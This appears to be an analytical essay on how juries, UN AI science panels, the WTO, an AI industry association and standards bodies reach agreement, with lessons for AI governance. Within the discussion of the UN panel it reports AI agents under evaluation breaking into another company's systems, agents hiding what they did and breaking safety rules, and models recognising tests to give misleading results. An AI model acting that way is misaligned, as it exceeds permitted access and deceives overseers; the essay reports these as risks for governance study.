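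*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that even this protection can fail. Under a unanimity rule, an expert's vote changes the result only if the other four have all voted to block. Suppose her own tests suggest that the model is safe, and the others vote according to their tests. Then whenever her vote matters, four sets of tests point to danger and one to safety. If danger and safety were equally likely to begin with, the model is now 77 percent likely to be dangerous, so she should vote to block despite her own evidence. If the others reason the same way, their votes are no longer good evidence of what their tests showed.

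In the model's equilibrium, experts whose tests suggest safety sometimes vote to block. The table shows the resulting error rates if everyone considers the two kinds of error equally bad.

| Experts | Rule | Fails to block a dangerous model | Blocks a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Majority | 32% | 32% |
| 5 | Unanimity, honest votes | 92% | 1% |
| 5 | Unanimity, strategic votes | 59% | 25% |
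| 11 | Majority | 25% | 25% |
| 11 | Unanimity, strategic votes | 57% | 28% |

With 11 experts, unanimity has higher rates of both kinds of error than majority voting. As the group grows, the error rates under unanimity stay near 56 and 30 percent, while those under majority voting fall towards zero.

Real people only partly behave like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested groups of three and six. Under unanimity, many people voted against their own evidence, roughly as the theory predicts, but the groups still made fewer wrongful "convictions" than under majority voting. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) showed that the problem largely disappears if members who want the same thing can talk before they vote. Diplomats talk for years, so strategic voting alone is probably a minor problem for them. Their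 conflicting goals are more serious, because they give each diplomat a reason to withhold inconvenient evidence.

### Why diplomats make a poor jury

The jury theorem's assumption that members share a goal is the one that fails most clearly in diplomacy. An ambassador may agree that a testing rule would catch dangerous models but vote against it under instructions to protect a company at home. Counting such votes shows how many governments would gain from the rule, not whether it works.

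The assumption of independence also fails, because delegates vote in blocs and, on AI, depend on the same few sources of evidence. If all five experts in the example relied on one company's test results, they would share a single opinion, which would be right 60 percent of the time.

Members must also do better than chance. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Delegates without any expertise are more or less guessing, and on a yes-or-no question a majority of guessers is right half the time, however many vote. A shared source of error can be worse than ignorance. If each expert is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right 32 percent of the time, and a larger group does even worse. The panel also notes that leading AI systems are getting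 better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, so committee members who trusted those tests could all be confident and wrong.

### What a veto is good for

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which focused on the losses a majority can impose on everyone else. Suppose a rule benefits three states by 3 each and harms two others by 10 each. The group loses 11 overall, but the rule passes by three votes to two. If the vote had to be unanimous, either of the losing states could block it.

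A veto need not block good rules. If the three states gain 10 each and the other two lose 3 each, the winners can pay the losers 4 apiece, and all five are better off. But each loser can hold out for much more than 4. Buchanan and Tullock therefore weighed the harm a member can expect from other people's decisions against the effort of reaching a decision. As the share of votes needed to pass a rule rises, the expected harm falls, reaching zero at unanimity, while the effort rises, steeply so near unanimity. They recommended the share that makes the total of the two smallest, which for everyday decisions is usually less than unanimity. They wanted unanimity mainly for choosing the constitution, including the voting rules themselves.

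This argument does not really conflict with Condorcet's, because his is about judging facts and this one is about dividing gains and losses. Nobody should have a veto over whether a test detects dangerous models, since that is a question of fact. But how much a country should give up for the sake of that test is a question of interests, and a government can reasonably insist on its own consent. For AI, though, a veto protects a state only from rules that other states make, and not from what they do when there is no rule, so the power to block treaties does not protect a country that fears an AI-assisted pandemic.

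Most negotiations mix the two questions. A government that dislikes the cost of a rule can dispute the evidence for it, which usually sounds better than admitting that the rule would hurt a local firm. (Engineers' committees try to limit this by requiring objectors to give technical reasons.)

### How capture works

A rule-making body is captured when the interests it is meant to regulate steer its decisions. Capture seldom requires bribery. A company with billions at stake will send people to every meeting, while a member of the public with only a little at stake will stay home. Regulators also rely on companies for data and may hope to work for them later. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

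Capture can do a lot of damage even when it affects only a minority of members. Suppose two of the five experts always vote against blocking a model because of their ties to its developer. The other three must then all vote to block it, so the group blocks a dangerous model only 0.6³, or about 22 percent, of the time, instead of 68 percent.

Excluding everyone with ties to industry would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, because they work for the companies that build them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for an expert commission on frontier AI, had co-authors from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Before the UN created its panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested allowing at most three experts with industry ties in each working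 group and creating a separate council through which companies could give advice. That compromise seems about right, since it gives the panel access to what the companies know while limiting their share in its judgments.

### Giving the facts to scientists

If governments are bad at judging facts together, they can ask scientists to do it and keep the bargaining for themselves, an approach they have tried twice for AI.

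The governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. The first edition, by 96 experts, appeared in January 2025, followed by shorter updates that October and November. The second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) appeared in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project and has ultimate responsibility for it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies reviewed drafts. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

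The UN General Assembly set up its own panel in August 2025, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Anyone could apply, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all serve in a personal capacity. The Inquirer reports that the United States objected to "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen and said it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese experts.

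The panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, after three months of work that included more than 60 online meetings. In September it published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which warned that the way developers now train agents can lead them to pursue their own goals, break safety rules on purpose and hide what they have done. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The UN does not review or approve these publications.

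### How independent are the panels?

Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments couldn't agree on detailed procedures, so they left the panel to write its own.

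Four of 40 members could not control a vote, and a captured panel is unlikely to have written the brief on OpenAI. But influence can also come through the evidence a panel uses. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers, or people close to them, for its claims about what AI can do. They also object that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and does not declare members' interests. They say these problems are not evidence of capture.

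A more serious allegation came in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. Ties to a company's funders are weaker grounds for suspicion than ties to the company, but publishing every member's interests would make these ties much easier to judge. The General Assembly already requires members to disclose their conflicts, so the information should exist.

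The panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so readers can't tell whether 39 members accepted a claim or 25 did. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its disagreements and say how confident it is in each finding. The jury theorem supports this proposal, because after 60 meetings, agreement among 40 people no longer reflects 40 independent judgments. It would help to know what they thought before they started talking.

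The two AI panels aren't independent of each other either. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two of the UN panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 safety report. Both panels warn that evidence about AI arrives too late for policymakers, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no people in common. Bengio is also an advocate, and two days after the UN panel released its brief, he urged the Security Council to act against uncontrolled AI (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He may well be right, but governments that disagree with his policy views now have an excuse to distrust the panel's findings.

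### Should governments approve the text?

Governments have a much larger role in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which they set up in 1988. They help define its questions and review its drafts. Experts write the full reports, but governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line.

| | AI Safety Report | UN AI panel | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments in choosing experts | Nominate advisers | Appoint all 40 members from the Secretary-General's list | Nominate authors and elect the bureau that selects them |
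| Who approves the text | The writers and their chair | The members | Experts for the full report; governments for the summary |
| Time between main reports | About a year | A year, by mandate | Six to seven years |
| Published by late 2026 | Two reports and two updates | A preliminary report and a brief | Six full assessments |

Line-by-line approval works by consensus, so it again lets the most reluctant party influence how facts are judged. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped to lead the IPCC's chapter on international cooperation, complained in a public letter that governments had agreed on his section of the summary only by removing whatever made any of them uncomfortable, which was almost three quarters of the text. The full chapter remained intact, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

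In return, governments find it harder to disown a summary they have approved, and climate negotiators use the IPCC's work. The 2021 Glasgow Climate Pact drew on its finding that emissions must fall 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5 degrees. However, approval doesn't guarantee support. At the 2018 climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report whose summary governments had approved two months earlier.

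Copying the climate panel (IPCC) would probably be a mistake for AI. A report that took six years would describe models that nobody uses any more, whereas the UN's AI panel assessed the OpenAI incident within months. A formal approval process would also give the United States, which has kept its distance from both AI panels, a veto over their findings. The literature review *International AI Institutions* cites the further objection that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, and that scientists still agree much less about some AI risks than about climate change.

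The AI panels lack the climate panel's influence on decisions. No known treaty or binding international decision rests on either panel's findings. The UN panel presented its report in July to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that cannot make rules. In November, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that countries must use the panel and the Dialogue to build cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His appeal was not a binding decision. The safety report has had some indirect influence. An expert group advising California's governor cited it in 2025, and the state's frontier AI law of that year drew on the group's advice.

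It is too early to hold this against the UN panel, because its members have been at work for less than a year. Its mandate is a more lasting limit, since it bars the panel from recommending policies or examining military AI. But the panel could still compare existing rules. The Preliminary Report counts dozens of instruments for building ethics and human rights into AI systems, and finds that they rarely measure whether they work. Which testing rules catch dangerous models is a factual question, and the panel could answer it without telling any government what to adopt.

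## How do trade bodies do on both counts?

Governments have made trade rules together since 1947, first under the GATT and since 1995 in the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members. For its first quarter-century, the WTO also had an appeals court whose rulings the losing side couldn't block, which is rare in international affairs. That court no longer works, and members struggle to agree on anything new. But the old rules remain in force, and some limit what governments can do about AI.

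### How one member stops the rest

The WTO decides almost everything by consensus. Its founding treaty allows a vote when consensus fails, but members have voted only a handful of times in thirty years, once to admit Ecuador, according to *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025). Van den Bossche, who once chaired the WTO's appeals court, sees good reasons for relying on consensus. It gives a small country the same formal voice as a large one, and governments are more likely to comply with decisions they didn't block. The founders expected members to object only when a vital national interest was at stake, but they didn't write that condition into the treaty.

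In 2024, 126 WTO members, 90 of them developing countries, finished an agreement to make foreign investment easier. It would bind only the governments that joined, but adding it to the WTO's rulebook required a consensus of all members, and India refused. South Africa and Turkey later refused too. Van den Bossche argues that the agreement would not have harmed India and that India was pursuing unrelated grievances. But India's position is logical, because it wants the WTO to settle older promises to developing countries before taking up new subjects, and it would lose much of its bargaining power if groups of members could add to the rulebook without its consent.

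Tariff agreements took much longer to reach as membership grew. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a 26 percent cut in 8 months. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38 percent cut among 125 parties. The number of parties rose less than sevenfold while the time rose more than elevenfold. One possible reason is that 19 countries form 171 pairs, each with its own trade to negotiate, and 125 form 7,750. But the Uruguay Round also covered services, farm subsidies and patents, and it created the WTO, so the extra members can't account for all of the delay. The next round opened in Doha in 2001 and has never finished.

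### What the court added, and how it stopped

Under the WTO's dispute procedure, a government that thinks another has broken the rules must first try to settle the dispute through talks. If that fails, a panel of trade experts decides, and until 2019 either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court. A government that lost had to drop the offending measure or offer other trade benefits as compensation. If it did neither, the WTO could authorise the winner to retaliate, for example by raising duties on the loser's goods.

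In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, the only punishment for cheating is to suspend cooperation. The WTO offered a milder penalty and a neutral finding that someone had cheated. That probably helped members keep promises they would otherwise have broken.

The founders left a gap, because rulings took effect unless every member opposed them, but appointing the judges still required an ordinary consensus. *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021) describes how the United States blocked new appointments as the judges' terms ended, until in December 2019 the court had fewer than the three members it needs to decide an appeal. The court now has no judges, so a government that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from becoming final by appealing. At a meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to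 start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

Meeting agendas have the same weakness. Venezuela once asked for a panel to examine American trade restrictions. No single member can veto such a request indefinitely, but the United States stopped this one by blocking the agenda of the meeting that would have considered it.

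The United States complains that the judges created obligations no government had agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Hart and Murrill note that other members shared some of these concerns, while the court's defenders blamed vague treaty texts. Both sides have a point, because negotiators often get consensus by leaving a clause vague, and a judge who later applies that clause can hardly avoid giving it a meaning that some government never accepted.

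Some members now use arbitration among themselves to replace the appeals process they lost. A future AI treaty could avoid the problem by protecting appointments, agendas and budgets from a veto, as well as rulings.

### The record in 2026

WTO trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Almost the only substantive decision before them was whether to extend a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and films, which members had renewed about every two years since 1998. According to the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members accepted an extension to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked it. The ban lapsed, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a General Council meeting in October did not revive it.

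The lapse may have done little practical damage so far. Channels TV (2026) points out that it doesn't impose duties, since each government can still choose not to charge them. The United States says dozens of countries have promised not to tax its digital exports. But governments that want to charge duties on imported digital services, probably including AI services, now have more freedom to try.

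Six months later, Cameroon gave its own explanation of what goes wrong at these conferences. In a paper quoted in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), it wrote that most ministers fly home after about two days, before members take decisions. This had happened at each of the last four conferences.

A separate agreement on electronic commerce has 67 participants, about 40 percent of the WTO's membership. They have not been able to add it to the WTO's rulebook either, so they announced interim arrangements to run it themselves, with the WTO's director-general holding the ratifications. India and Pakistan questioned whether she had the authority to do this, and the United States and Brazil joined them in July, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Pakistan reportedly has no problem with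 the agreement's contents, so a text can fail to get through even when no one opposes its substance. The participants are going ahead anyway. Switzerland, for example, is consulting on the agreement until January 2027, according to Ziegler's *WTO* (2026).

WTO members have been discussing reform since 2022. In October 2026 Norway's ambassador said that they were stuck and that he was "not really" optimistic (quoted in Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus*, 2026). Changing how consensus works would itself need wide agreement, and many African, Caribbean and Pacific members call the principle non-negotiable because it protects the smallest and poorest countries. Nearly every country that matters to trade has joined the WTO and stayed, but its members now struggle to agree on anything new.

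### Who gains from the rules?

Hoffman and colleagues found that trade treaties were among the few treaties that consistently had their intended effects. It is less clear that those effects were good for everyone. On the standard view, a trade agreement helps a government resist local industries that want protection, because exporters who hope to sell abroad oppose it. In *What Do Trade Agreements Really Do?*, Rodrik (2018) argues that agreements can also give power to other well-organised interests, such as drug companies, banks and multinational firms.

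Falling tariffs make this more likely. In textbook models, the waste a tariff causes rises roughly with the square of its rate. Cutting a tariff from 40 to 30 percent therefore removes 700 units of waste (40² − 30²), while cutting it from 10 percent to zero removes only 100. Each cut also moves money between producers and consumers, and that amount shrinks much more slowly as tariffs fall. Once tariffs are low, negotiators have few large gains left from cutting them, and they turn to domestic rules on patents, investment and product safety, where a common rule need not benefit both sides. Rodrik says such agreements could raise labor or environmental standards, but could also be "purely redistributive".

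The usual test case is TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. It requires most members to offer patents lasting at least twenty years in every field of technology, including medicines, which many developing countries had excluded from patenting. A committee of about a dozen American companies, including Pfizer and IBM, lobbied for it and helped draft proposals. When a poor country starts granting patents on medicines, patients there may pay more, and much of the extra profit goes abroad. The world gains overall only if that profit leads companies to invent or supply drugs they otherwise would not.

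Defenders of TRIPS reply that countries without patents benefited from research that others paid for. They add that companies launch new drugs sooner where they can patent them. TRIPS was also part of a package in which rich countries promised to remove their quotas on textiles, so judging it alone leaves out what developing countries got in return.

The evidence from India partly supports each side. Before the country introduced patents on medicines in 2005, the economists Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia estimated that it would lose about $305 million a year if patents drove local copies of one group of antibiotics off the market. Patients would bear most of that loss, while foreign producers would gain only about $20 million. The actual effect was much milder. Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal found in 2016 that a patent had raised a drug's price by only 3 to 6 percent on average, with little effect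 on how much was sold. India had limited the damage by refusing patents on minor changes to known drugs, among other safeguards.

Kyle and McGahan reported in 2012 that patents in developing countries had not brought the promised benefit of more research on the diseases that mainly affect poor people. So Rodrik's argument seems right about medicines in poor countries, even though the harm was smaller than critics forecast. Negotiators could have written a better rule by tying the length of patents to national income, instead of mostly giving poorer countries more time to reach the same standard.

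Members have also been slow to correct TRIPS. In 2003 they agreed that countries without drug factories could import generic copies made under a compulsory licence, which lets a manufacturer copy a drug without the patent holder's consent. The amendment making this permanent came into force only in 2017.

### When trade rules discourage other treaties

A powerful trade body can also affect agreements it has no part in writing. Cihon and colleagues report that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures, or even discussing them, for fear of clashing with WTO rules. Scholars call this a chilling effect. Trade measures matter because they give outsiders a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. But the WTO's basic principle is that a member must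 treat all other members equally, and a restriction aimed only at countries outside another treaty may break it.

The size of this effect is uncertain, because nobody can count the clauses that negotiators never proposed. Later treaties on persistent chemicals and on mercury did restrict trade with countries that had not joined them, so the fear has not stopped all negotiators. But the 1992 climate convention already contained wording borrowed from the GATT, which suggests some of the caution is older than the WTO.

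For AI, this effect could weaken one of the few tools that countries that build no frontier models have, which is refusing market access to developers from countries that reject a strict rule. WTO rules make an exception for measures that protect life or health, but a government has to show that its measure is necessary and doesn't discriminate arbitrarily. The rules also make an exception for national security. When China complained to the WTO in 2022 about American controls on advanced chips, the United States answered that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss security. That defence might also work for rules about dangerous AI, although a country that depends on American goodwill would find it harder to use against American companies.

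### Can a trade agreement stop an AI inspection?

Several trade agreements forbid governments to demand source code (the text programmers write to tell a computer what to do) from foreign companies as a condition for importing, selling or using their software. These clauses are meant to protect trade secrets, which governments might otherwise pass to local competitors. The Pacific trade agreement known as the CPTPP has had such a clause in force since 2018, but it covers only mass-market software and excludes critical infrastructure. The clause in the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) covers software generally and also protects the algorithms expressed in the code.

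Suppose Canada required every developer to show its training code to an inspector before selling a frontier model there. An American company could object that Canada had made access to the code a condition of sale, which the USMCA forbids. Canada could cite an exception in the same clause, which lets a regulator or court obtain code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as it protects the code from disclosure. The company might reply that a routine check of every model isn't specific. Both readings are plausible, and a cautious ministry might drop the requirement to avoid a dispute.

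The exception also covers only regulators and courts, so a law that gave independent researchers or private auditors their own right to see the code would probably fall outside it. Canada could try the broader exceptions for health and security, but it would then have to defend the whole scheme instead of citing text that plainly allowed it.

Three things currently limit how much these clauses matter. First, inspectors can test how a model behaves without seeing its code, and most evaluations work that way, though inspectors will want to look inside more often if models keep getting better at recognising tests. Second, it is unclear whether the clauses cover a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training that largely determine what it does, because nobody writes those as code. Third, the clauses protect only foreign companies. They don't limit what the United States can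 demand from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they mainly restrict the countries that import those companies' models.

A carefully written law can avoid most of the conflict. The EU AI Act lets authorities ask for a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to check that the system complies and other tests and documents have proved insufficient. That looks much more like a specific inspection than a general condition of sale. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting a source-code clause in the WTO's e-commerce talks, saying that it needed room to regulate technology, and the agreement that the 67 participants reached doesn't contain one.

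### Why a weak standard gains legal weight

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is meant to stop governments from using product rules to keep out imports. If a relevant international standard exists, governments must base their technical regulations on it, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate goal such as safety. A regulation that serves such a goal and follows the standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A stricter regulation does not get this presumption, and the government may have to defend it in a dispute.

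The European Union learned this in a dispute over sardines. Its regulation allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as sardines, while an international food standard allowed others to be sold under that name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". Peru complained and won in 2002. The court required Peru to show that the standard was effective and appropriate for the EU's goals, which helps governments that want to depart from a standard. But it also held that a standard can count as international even if the body that wrote it did not adopt it by consensus.

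The agreement does not require a standard to be the best one available. WTO members have listed principles for writing international standards, but most concern procedure, such as openness and transparency. So if a standards body adopted a weak test for dangerous AI models, that test could discourage governments from demanding more. A government that copied the test would be fairly safe from challenge, while one that demanded more would have to be ready to show why the test was not enough.

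The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods but not services, so it applies more clearly to AI built into cars, medical devices and other goods than to a chatbot that people use over the internet. The EU notified the WTO of its draft AI Act under this agreement in 2021, which suggests that it expected the agreement to cover at least part of the law.

### An association of AI companies

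"Trade body" can also mean an association of companies in one industry. The main one for developers of the most capable AI models is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical papers on how to test and secure models, and it set up a fund with outside donors of more than $10 million for safety research. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people who misuse them, and worrying new capabilities.

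| Test | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|
| Agreement: who joined | Six large American companies by 2024; no Chinese developers, and not Elon Musk's xAI |
| Agreement: how fast | Twenty months from the Forum's founding to the information-sharing agreement |
| Agreement: how durable | Voluntary, and too young to judge |
| Soundness: depth | Members may share warnings they would otherwise keep to themselves, but accept no limits on what they build or release |
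| Soundness: fit to the risk | Useful when one method of attack works on several companies' models; no help against pressure to release a model too early |
| Soundness: means of checking | Members exchange the information privately, so outsiders can't tell how much they share |
| Soundness: ease of correction | Easy, since a few companies can rewrite a contract without asking any parliament |

The Forum can reach agreement easily because it asks little of its members, which also makes the agreement modest. If someone finds a way to trick one company's model into explaining how to make a weapon, the same trick may well work on the others' models, and the company loses little by warning them. Members therefore have less reason to cheat than countries in a tariff treaty do. A company might still stay quiet about a weakness that would embarrass it or a capability that gives it a lead, and without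 outside checks nobody could tell.

Capture is also a risk, although the Forum is open about representing companies. Its papers help define terms such as "frontier AI safety framework", and regulators with few experts of their own may adopt those definitions because nobody else has written any. The companies know the technology best, so their definitions could be good, but they have little reason to propose one that would stop them from releasing their own models.

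The Forum would find it harder to agree on the limits its current agreement lacks. A joint promise to delay a dangerous model might be sound, but competition authorities could treat it as an illegal deal among rivals to hold back products. The companies would also hesitate to delay their models while developers outside the Forum carried on. A government could solve the first problem by granting a legal exemption or imposing the delay itself, but the second would remain as long as some developers were outside its reach.

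## How do technical standards bodies do on both counts?

Companies also write rules together in technical standards bodies, which have a wider membership and much stricter procedures than industry associations. Standards are usually voluntary, but governments can give them legal weight by referring to them in laws, and trade rules discourage governments from departing from them. Three sets of bodies matter most for AI: ISO and IEC, two worldwide organisations that share a committee on computing; CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts; and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the protocols that run the internet.

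### Who votes, and how many must agree

At ISO and IEC, national standards institutes, such as Germany's DIN, vote on each standard. Experts, most of them sent by their employers, write a draft in a working group. Countries on the responsible committee comment on it until the chair finds there is consensus, and then every national institute has 12 weeks to vote. Under the procedures of ISO/IEC (2026), a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries active on the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

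Suppose 30 active countries vote, 21 for a draft and 9 against. The draft fails despite 70 percent support, because 30 percent against is too many. If ten countries that took no part in the committee also vote in favour, the share against falls to 9 out of 40, or 22.5 percent, and the draft passes. Abstentions don't count, nor do votes against submitted without technical comments.

Consensus at ISO means general agreement without "sustained opposition" from any important part of the interests concerned, after an effort to reconcile the arguments. The committee's leaders decide which interests are important and can proceed even if they fail to resolve the opposition. This is looser than consensus at the WTO, where a single member can block a text.

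CEN and CENELEC define consensus in the same words but weight the votes. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), a CEN standard needs 55 percent of the votes cast, from countries with at least 65 percent of the voters' combined population. CENELEC, which deals with electrical equipment, requires a simple majority and 71 percent of the weighted votes. If the European Commission requested the standard, officials also count the votes of the EU's members and closest partners separately, and if the two counts differ, the separate count decides the result (CEN's *Voting policy*). Britain and Turkey, which belong to CEN, therefore can't block a standard that the EU wants for its own laws. Countries bound by the result must adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

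Only national institutes vote in ISO, so companies and campaigners have to persuade their own country's committee or outnumber their opponents on it. In 2007 about twenty companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined Sweden's committee shortly before it voted on whether Microsoft's document format should become an ISO standard. Sweden voted yes, then annulled its vote because one company had voted twice.

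### Answering objections instead of counting them

The IETF has no members, so it can't say who would be entitled to vote. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and argue, and the group's chair then decides whether there is "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the group has to consider every technical objection and either change the draft or give a reason for leaving it alone, but doesn't have to satisfy the person who objected.

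In one of Resnick's two examples, a hundred participants are ready to publish a protocol, but five warn that it will congest the network because it has no way to slow down. If nobody answers the five, there is no consensus. In the other, a few experts have answered an engineer's objection, and he recruits a hundred colleagues, some from sales and marketing, to repeat it. When the chair asks for their reasons, they have none, so the chair may go ahead despite their objections.

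Sweden's new committee members would have achieved little under this procedure. The procedure also rules out a trade that diplomats often make, in which two parties each drop an objection to the other's proposal. Resnick points out that such a trade leaves both problems unsolved. To discourage people from thinking in terms of votes, chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against an idea, and use the result to decide which objections to discuss first.

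| Body | Who decides | What a standard needs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | National institutes, one vote each | Two-thirds of active members in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN | National institutes | 55 percent of votes, from countries with 65 percent of the voters' population |
| CENELEC | National institutes | A simple majority, and 71 percent of the weighted votes |
| IETF | The working group's chair, subject to review and appeal | A considered answer to every technical objection |

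The IETF's method depends heavily on the chair, who may misunderstand an objection or favour their employer's technology. Participants can appeal, but an appeals board would find it hard to reconstruct a long technical argument. Resnick wrote his document partly because working groups were drifting towards majority rule, so it describes an ideal as much as a practice. The method also suits questions of fact better than questions about how much risk the public should accept.

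### What holding out achieves

Some delay in setting standards may be useful, although slow standards bodies have a reputation for wasting time. The IEC reported in 1991 that its standards took 87 months on average. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, modelled two companies that propose rival standards. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not the other's. They can't compromise or pay each other, and neither earns anything until one concedes. Both then benefit in proportion to the quality of the winning proposal, but the winner gets a larger share.

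A company with a good proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. The company with the worse proposal therefore concedes first, and the better standard wins even though nobody else can tell which one is better. The drawback is the delay, which grows with the gap between the winner's share and the loser's.

Suppose the quality of each proposal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The table uses Farrell and Simcoe's formulas to show the average quality of the chosen standard, reduced to account for the time taken to choose it. In the last column, a neutral member who knows nothing about quality lets the companies hold out for a while and then picks a winner at random.

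| Winner's share compared with loser's | Hold out until one concedes | Toss a coin at once | Hold out, then a neutral member picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 67 | 50 | 67 |
| Twice as large | 53 | 50 | 57 |
| Three times as large | 46 | 50 | 55 |

Holding out works very well when the companies have little at stake in whose proposal wins. When the winner gets three times as much as the loser, the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of a better choice, and a coin toss would work better. The neutral member does better than holding out or a coin toss, because the weakest proposals drop out early and most of the later delay is spent choosing between two good ones. Greater patience doesn't improve the result in the first column, because more patient companies hold out for longer.

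The model assumes that a company holds out only because its proposal is good. A rich company can also afford to hold out, so in practice delay may favour large firms. The model also assumes that both companies prefer either standard to none, which is reasonable for internet protocols but doubtful for safety rules that some companies would rather avoid.

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, tested whether commercial conflict slows consensus, using 2,601 IETF drafts from 1993 to 2003, when the internet turned from an academic network into a business. He measured commercial interest by the share of addresses on each group's mailing list that belonged to commercial domains, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Commercial groups may also be slower because they have harder technical problems. To account for this, Simcoe used documents that the IETF publishes as information or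 experiments, not as standards, to estimate how long the work would have taken without a conflict. These documents go through the same review, but companies have less reason to fight over them.

Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to a standard, beyond its effect on the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. This is good evidence that commercial conflict slows agreement, though email addresses are a crude measure of people's interests. Simcoe didn't measure quality, so his results can't show whether the extra months produced better standards.

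### A flawed standard that passed, and a suspect one that failed

Encryption depends on random numbers that outsiders can't predict. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which ISO had adopted the year before. The generator was slower than its alternatives, and cryptographers soon found that its output wasn't quite random. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that it could also contain a trapdoor.

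The generator keeps a secret number, s, and uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. In each round it multiplies Q by s to produce its output, and P by s to produce the next secret number. An outsider who sees the output shouldn't be able to work out either secret. But suppose that whoever chose the points made P equal to d times Q and kept d. Then

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

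so multiplying the point behind the output by d gives the next secret number, and with it the outputs that follow. The standard removes 16 bits from each output, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try.

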